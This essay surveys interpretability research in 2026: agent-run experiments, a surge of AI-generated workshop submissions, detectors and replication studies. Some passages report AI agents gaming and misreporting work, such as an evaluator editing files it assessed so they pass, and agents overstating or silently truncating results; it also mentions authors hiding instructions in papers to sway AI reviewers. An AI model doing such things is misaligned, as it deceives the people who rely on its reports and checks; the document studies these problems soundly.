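Free tools for that second week keep improving. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, which reveals words that a model may be using in its reasoning but hasn't written. The original Jacobian lens averages over many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate correction for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. Kola Ayonrinde led the work in a fellowship programme, and the code, the finished lenses and a browser demo are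 public. A newcomer who sees a suspicious word can predict how removing the matching direction will change the model's behaviour, then test that prediction.

Followers of Hendrycks would study directions rather than search for circuits. They would write pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as honesty, calculate a direction from them and test whether it changes the model's behaviour. This takes days and fits the DeepMind approach almost perfectly, as long as they also compare the results with simply asking the model to be honest. Potts's advice to study something people care about also suits a short project, but his call for deep theory does not.

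A newcomer who shares Bau's or Cammarata's aims could examine a few neurons in an open model, write down what each one does and test the descriptions on new text. The descriptions could be right or wrong even if they never had a practical use. The DeepMind team would want a good reason to do this in GPT-2 small, where so many newcomers began. It thinks small models are too different from current ones, and that researchers can easily end up studying quirks found nowhere else.

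The two-week limit hurts some projects more than others. In the ten-week research phase of MATS, a participant could try five directions by keeping to the limit, but could finish only two by spending four weeks on each. A beginner usually can't tell which idea is best, so several short attempts are probably worth more than one long one. Someone with an experienced mentor has more reason to persist, because the mentor can tell a slow project from a hopeless one.

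### Cheap entry or weak feedback

Little of the evidence in this dispute concerns newcomers. Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples come largely from professional researchers, and the Chinchilla study took months of intensive work on a model few outsiders could have run. Established laboratories made these mistakes too, which suggests that easy entry is not the main problem. Several results looked convincing until someone tried random weights, another dataset or a different task format, which supports the complaint about feedback.

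The DeepMind team's account of 2024 supports it even more clearly. The team had expertise and enormous computing resources, but still spent months improving a metric whose meaning it couldn't explain. It changed direction after comparing SAEs with simple baselines on practical tasks. Most of those tests needed very little compute compared with training the SAEs, and outsiders ran several of them using the team's releases.

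Bau and Ngo argue, without claiming that feedback is strong, that some valuable research must go without it for a long time. That is a reason to give certain people patience and funding, but not a reason for a beginner to skip a test that would take an afternoon. Anthropic's update doesn't directly address either complaint, since Lindsey's main reasons are new problems in deployed models, but real incidents are a harder test of an explanation than a plausible label is.

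Easy entry into the field can still make weak feedback more harmful, because more people produce results that nobody checks. Showing that entry itself is too easy would require comparing newcomers' and experts' work on similar questions, using the same tests for both. Neither Hendrycks nor the DeepMind team makes that comparison.

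## AI agents, the 2026 surge in papers and the checking of results

Free libraries spared newcomers from building their own tools, but somebody still had to write the code for each experiment. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now write much of that code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that by April, starting interpretability research often took only "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt".

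Agents have made experiments cheaper to check as well as to run, though they are better at some kinds of checking than others.

### How an agent runs an experiment

An agent uses the same libraries as a person. Given a request in plain English, it writes a script that loads a model and reads or patches some activations. It then runs the script and fixes any errors. Scribe, a free tool from Goodfire, lets the agent work in a Jupyter notebook, which records the code, outputs and errors. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built research agents on Scribe in *The Story is Not the Science*. Many of the agents' errors concerned the shapes of attention heads and residual streams. An agent could often recover by printing the shapes, or listing the names the library accepts, and trying again.

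Zach Goldfine, who was learning the field from the ARENA exercises, wrote MechInterp-Replication, a set of instructions and scripts for agents. Its one-sentence sample request asks the agent to replicate a named paper on a small Qwen model on the user's own computer, then submit the results to a shared repository. Goldfine first used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, in six open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters.

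David Chanin had Claude try to improve sparse autoencoders by itself. Claude could measure its progress because Chanin's benchmark consists of 16,000 artificial features, so the correct answer is known. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned models and asked agents to work out what the training was about. An agent that could see how the training had changed the model's activations did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim as agents that could only question the model, and over 30 times better on specific details. In both cases the researchers already knew the answer and could check the results against it. A newcomer who asks an agent to find the circuit for sarcasm may get a write-up that looks just as finished, but has no known answer to check it against.

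### 801 submissions to one workshop

The best data on what followed come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which the field's researchers have held at three large machine learning conferences. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended the second workshop. The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, only seven months after the previous edition.

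The programme chairs, who are experts in the subject, read hundreds of the 2026 abstracts and often read one three times without understanding what it claimed. They used software to flag abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated and references to papers that don't exist, and a chair then looked at every flagged paper. They rejected 59 of the 801 papers before review, either because the abstract made no sense or because the invented references were egregious.

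Solo-authored papers also rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, or from about 13 papers to roughly 200. That increase accounts for a little over a quarter of the growth in submissions. The share of submissions from people who were first author on more than one rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six.

The workshop had room for roughly 200 posters. To avoid rejecting good papers for lack of space, the chairs accepted others as "virtual posters". This helped newcomers, but it also made the number of accepted papers a weaker measure of what experts thought worth hearing.

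### What the AI-text scores measure

The chairs ran every paper through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, using the method that the conference NeurIPS (2026) had applied to position papers a few months earlier. Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. Windows with a probability above 0.75 count as flagged:

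AI score = flagged windows ÷ all windows

A score of 100% therefore means that the detector found AI text in every part of the paper, not that AI wrote every word.

By this measure, over 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers, the ones reviewers liked best, had fewer than a quarter of their windows flagged as AI-written. The flagged share was higher for other accepted papers and highest for rejected ones. The chairs had used the same detector to pick candidates for early rejection, which explains part of this pattern. Some reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like a chatbot. But early rejections can't explain the difference between spotlights and other accepted papers, so people probably wrote more of the good papers themselves.

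The detector seems reliable at recognising fully human papers. NeurIPS tried it on 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, and none had half their windows flagged, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. AI proofreading and light editing did not trigger it either, though NeurIPS tested those on only ten passages. Scores for mixed writing are less reliable. When NeurIPS cut the windows to about 100 words, the share of its position papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Reports of the percentage of "AI-written" papers should therefore state the window size.

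A larger limitation is that the detector measures only prose. It may flag a paper by a careful researcher whose first language isn't English and who did every experiment by hand but let Claude write the text. It may also miss a thoughtless experiment run by an agent if someone rewrote the result in their own words. The chairs acknowledge this, and readers can't tell from their figures how many of the 801 papers were wrong.

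They scored the reviews in the same way. In 2024 nearly all of them appeared to be human-written. By 2026 the detector flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and the entire text of 17%. Heavily AI-generated papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-generated reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. For 24 such papers that had received both kinds, the AI-generated reviews scored them 1.38 points higher on average. This comparison is fairer because both reviews concern the same paper, but the sample is small. It also doesn't show that AI reviewers favor AI-generated text, since they might give higher scores to all papers.

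### Why submissions grew

The chairs don't try to separate the possible causes, which include better interpretability tools, AI tools for writing and coding, and the general growth of AI research.

AI research as a whole is growing too slowly to explain the last jump. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 2,445 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, a rise of about 30% a year. The workshop's submissions rose 150% in seven months. Accepted papers and submissions are different measures, and a young subject can grow faster than its parent field, but the gap is very wide.

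AI writing and coding tools are the most likely cause of the most recent surge in papers. Interpretability tools don't explain its timing well, because TransformerLens, Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer were all available before the 2025 workshop. The rise in people working alone also extends well beyond interpretability. At TMLR, a journal that covers all of machine learning, single-author papers increased 13-fold in one year.

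The free libraries may still have helped direct the surge in papers toward interpretability. An agent can finish an interpretability project on a small model with no laboratory or human subjects and hardly any computing budget, which is not true of most sciences. To test this, someone could compare the workshop's growth with that of workshops on subjects that need expensive equipment or data.

### Thirty pieces of research, run again

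Reviewers normally read a paper and trust its experiments. Bai and colleagues, mostly at the University of Chicago, tested what happens when reviewers also run the code. They chose interpretability because it makes claims about specific mechanisms, which others can test by repeating an intervention or trying it on another model.

The researchers collected 30 studies. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a published finding, and in another ten it had explored an open question, such as which circuits handle sarcasm. People had written the remaining ten. An evaluator built on Claude Code then answered yes-or-no questions about whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, whether the code ran and gave the reported numbers, and whether the finding held for new examples or another model. The evaluator could not see the report while it repeated an experiment, so it couldn't copy the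 expected result. Three of the researchers did the same job by hand, with one assigned to each study.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. The first figure includes minor problems, such as missing packages and errors that an agent soon fixed, but other failures were serious. One agent's replication of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small had a faithfulness of −4.2%, compared with 87% for the original, which means that on average it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. The agent still concluded that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the published conclusion in training.

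Another agent, replicating the acronym study, reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave a better result, 0.72, so the agent had no obvious reason to hide the shortcut, and a reader of the report could not have found it. People's work also had faults. One repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in the paper, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open because its file was missing some closing brackets.

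The human judges and the evaluator together reported 138 problems. The judges found 87 and the evaluator found 118, including 51 that the judges had missed. This comparison somewhat favors the evaluator, because it ran three times and a failure in any run counted against the project, while each person judged once. Some of the 51 are also matters of taste, such as whether repeated blocks of code are redundant. The judges were also study authors, so they were rating their own system when they scored the quality of the evaluator's work at over 4.7 out of 5.

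The comparison with weaker evaluators is more convincing. When Bai and colleagues let the evaluator read only the report, or read the code without running it, its agreement with the human judges fell from over 80% to about 45%. The checks have yes-or-no answers, so this is slightly worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. An AI reviewer that sees only the paper, as most do, is apparently not much use for this kind of checking.

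The human judges took 2.2 hours per project on average. At that rate, running the code behind all 742 papers that reached the workshop's reviewers would take one person about 41 working weeks. The evaluator took under half an hour for agents' projects and about an hour for people's. A field this size could therefore feasibly check whether its code runs and its numbers match, if authors submit usable code.

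### Sixteen claims without the papers

Repeating an experiment with the original code can reproduce the authors' mistakes. A stricter test is to give someone only the claim and see whether they can design an experiment that supports it. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mechanist* with a system of AI agents, which they released in August. One agent proposes hypotheses, another runs experiments, a third checks whether the results hold when the method, data or model changes, and a fourth sends back faulty work. The system can search about 13,000 earlier studies and use 32 standard methods, each with working code and notes on how it tends to fail.

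The researchers gave Mechanist the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, but not the papers or their code. Three human experts scored how well it chose data, designed experiments, carried them out and analysed the results. Its scores ranged from 83.3% for design to 92.2% for execution. These were roughly 9 to 13% above Claude Code working without the extra material, and 31 to 38% above AI Scientist, an older system for automated research. On papers about safety, Mechanist scored 67.4% and Claude Code 48.2%.

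AI Scientist failed mostly because of practical problems, such as missing software and unusual file layouts, and often used up its budget before doing much science. Claude Code handled these problems but made mistakes that a specialist would notice. In one steering experiment, it replaced the required method with a more common one. It also used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data.

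These scores rate how carefully each system worked, not how many of the 16 claims held up, which readers of those papers would most like to know. Part of the analysis score also depends on agreeing with the original paper or giving a plausible reason for the difference, so a system can earn credit for repeating a published mistake. Withholding a paper doesn't help if it was in the model's training data, as may have been the case for the agent with the −4.2% circuit.

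Mechanist also produced its own research, including a project that closely resembles the newcomers' circuit studies of 2022 to 2024. Small models tend to confuse what a person believes with what is true, for example when a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head in layer 4 cut accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at 0.71. Switching off random heads made little difference, and similar heads turned up in OLMo, a different family of models.

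Few weekend projects had that many controls, but the finding may not matter much for the models people use. The net improvement from turning up the right heads fell from 15.3% in a model with 410 million parameters to 8.8% at 1 billion and 3.5% at 2.8 billion.

Another of Mechanist's projects concerns subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another by training on text seemingly unrelated to that trait. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give dangerous advice about laboratory work, kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe, and trained a "student" model on those. The student then gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that combined text and pictures, compared with 18.3% for the student of an ordinary teacher. If subliminal learning explains the difference, developers can't make training data safe just by filtering out bad answers. An obvious alternative explanation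 is that GPT-4o let some subtly bad advice through.

The write-up is inconsistent about the teacher model, which shows why running the code matters. In the main text, the teacher and the student both start from Qwen3.5-9B, but in the appendix the teacher is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Experiments on subliminal learning normally use the same starting model for both, and transfer between different models would be more surprising. The inconsistency may be a writing error, and the public code should show which version is correct.

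### How far agents can check agents

Agents are already useful for checking whether code runs, whether the numbers match the report and whether an experiment used all its data. People skip these checks because they are tedious. In one of Bai and colleagues' cases, a human judge criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification. The AI evaluator found that the code made the switch only if another model failed to load.

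People were better than the evaluator at noticing when a number didn't support a claim in the report. One agent reported that a neuron had an effect of +0.13 across a range of multilingual tasks. A human judge noticed that the figure came from the translation task alone, but the evaluator missed this.

Agents also tend to be lenient evaluators. In early runs, Bai and colleagues' evaluator sometimes edited the files it was supposed to assess so they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers locked the files and tightened the instructions, which nearly stopped the behaviour. In the Mechanist study, two AI judges ranked the three systems in the same order as the human experts but found smaller differences between them. Wang, Fang and colleagues think the experts were more sensitive to subtle errors of method. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to automate checking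 completely, because subtle errors are the ones that remain when obvious ones are easy to remove.

A person who relies on an agent's report needs a way to test the agent. The simplest is to plant known errors, such as a swapped label or a metric calculated on half the data, and count how many the agent finds. This takes an afternoon, and the person would learn more about the agent from it than from the agent's agreement with three colleagues.

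### Public review and replication

Conference reviewers see a paper once, under a deadline. Lan and colleagues, who used the conflicting accounts of group-theory networks to argue for better auditing, propose a public site where review never closes. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and small corrections, most of which now get lost in Discord servers and social media threads. Contributors could show their record on the site to employers, as programmers do with public code. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising them. Agents would trace which claims depend on which, so that everyone following a claim would get a warning if an assumption behind it proved false.

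The software would probably be easy to build. It would be harder to get enough time from experts, who gain little prestige from checking other people's work and would have to do it indefinitely. Lan and colleagues admit that the site doesn't have active users yet. They also expect the objection that standards would discourage new ideas, and reply that the rules should be minimal and easy to change. A greater danger may be that a public site would attract AI-generated comments, just as the workshop attracted AI-generated papers.

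Second Look Research pays people to replicate studies, and in summer 2026 it ran a fellowship for repeating AI safety experiments. Many of the fellowship's most interesting results came from running old experiments on newer models, which addresses a weakness that interpretability research has had since the first GPT-2 circuits. The organisation thinks that one well-placed researcher with enough funding could rerun the most important safety studies each time a leading model comes out. Studies of model internals could be rerun this way only on open models. A small group must also choose which studies to repeat and will naturally choose famous ones, so most of the 801 submissions would never be repeated.

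Replication software like Goldfine's could cover more of them at very little cost, but its replications also need checking. If an agent fails to reproduce a result, either the original was wrong or the agent made a mistake, and a beginner may not be able to tell which. Lin and colleagues wanted the software to produce code and notebooks as well as tables, so that others could quickly rerun a replication. They also wanted its replications compared with ones done by hand. Until someone makes that comparison, a successful replication from such a tool is encouraging, but a failed one is mainly a reason to look more closely.

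### Limits on submissions

Conferences have also tried to reduce the number of papers. For 2027, ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, limits each author to 20 submissions, at most one of which can have no author who has published at a major venue in the field. In 2026, about a fifth of ICLR's submissions had no author qualified to review. The conference rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate.

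The limit of 20 affects very few authors, since fewer than 0.2% exceeded it the year before. The limit of one affects almost only newcomers. The organisers acknowledge that many papers from this group were excellent, and that the rule gives established researchers an incentive to lend their names to work they didn't do. The rule also favours beginners who have a mentor, such as through MATS, over those who learned from free notebooks.

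ICLR rejects any excess papers at random until every author is within the limits. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025), a study of 11 years of the conference's data, found that better selection could avoid up to 19% of these rejections. Rejecting a paper with several over-limit authors brings all of them closer to their limits at once, so fewer papers have to be rejected.

TMLR limits submissions with a rule from Shah's *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, under which a paper uses less of each author's annual allowance when it has more authors. Someone who submits only solo papers may submit two a year, while someone whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. Nine people who work separately can therefore submit 18 papers between them, but only nine if they put all their names on every paper. This removes much of the incentive to trade authorships within an active group, but it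 doesn't stop a person from listing eight friends as co-authors who weren't going to submit anything. Active reviewers get twice the allowance, which rewards them for reviewing, where help is scarce.

### Putting names to rejected papers

The workshop's chairs suggest publishing every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names after review. This would take almost no extra effort. Reviewers still wouldn't know whose paper they were judging, but authors would know that their names would eventually be public.

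There is some evidence that people would care about being named. The chairs asked people who had submitted heavily AI-generated abstracts for permission to quote the abstracts as examples, and nearly all refused. But ICLR has published the names of rejected papers' authors for years and still has the problem. Jessica Hullman reports in *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* (2026) that ICLR received over 60,000 abstracts for 2027 and that student reviewers complained about unreadable AI-generated papers. The threat of a bad reputation probably does little to deter someone who has no reputation yet and may never submit again. It could be more likely to deter a cautious beginner whose first paper is honest but clumsy.

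Stricter conferences ask authors to show that they understand their work. STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, limits authors to five papers and requires a video explaining each one. Hullman isn't sure these are the right steps but prefers them to ICLR's caution. Someone who did the research can easily make a video. However, AI can help prepare the script, and somebody has to watch the video.

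Reviewers also need rules. ICLR (2026) required reviewers for its 2026 conference to disclose any use of AI, and Pangram estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews entirely. Hullman thinks mandatory disclosure just means that nobody discloses. Hullman argues that conferences should use tested AI tools to run the technical checks themselves, including rerunning key results, and leave reviewers to judge whether the work is new and important. That division fits what Bai and colleagues found about the strengths of AI and human reviewers. It also carries a risk that ordinary reviewing doesn't, because three reviewers who read the same automated summary will tend to make the same mistake. Authors would also learn to write for the AI tools, and some have already hidden instructions in their papers to raise their scores from AI judges.

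### Choosing what to ask

These checks would not help a researcher choose which experiment to run. A paper can pass every test of reproducibility and still describe a circuit that researchers had no reason to study. ICLR's organisers write that AI systems have poor taste in research questions even when their answers are correct, and they mention "slopterpretability", a new word from the chairs of another conference.

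Agents can produce many ideas. Wang, Fang and colleagues had Mechanist write 140 hypotheses in each of four areas to measure how varied its ideas were. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.6-sol rated a smaller set of hypotheses for novelty, impact and testability, and it rated Mechanist's higher than those of the other systems. The comparison didn't test whether the highest-rated hypotheses are true or useful more often than the others. That would require running the experiments, which is now the easy part of the research. Wang, Fang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and the standards of evidence.

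People may have an advantage over AI agents when an idea comes from outside the field. Michael Kenney, who has a background in the physical sciences, took a method biologists use to find recurring patterns in gene networks and applied it to attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. Lin and colleagues thought this was the sort of thing an agent was least likely to try, at least for now.

Nanda once estimated that learning the basics would take 35 to 100 hours. Part of that time went on writing code that an agent can now write in minutes, so a beginner can finish a first project much sooner. But many people learned to recognize wrong results by debugging patching experiments, and a beginner who skips that stage will find it harder to see that a score of −4.2% isn't strong evidence for anything.
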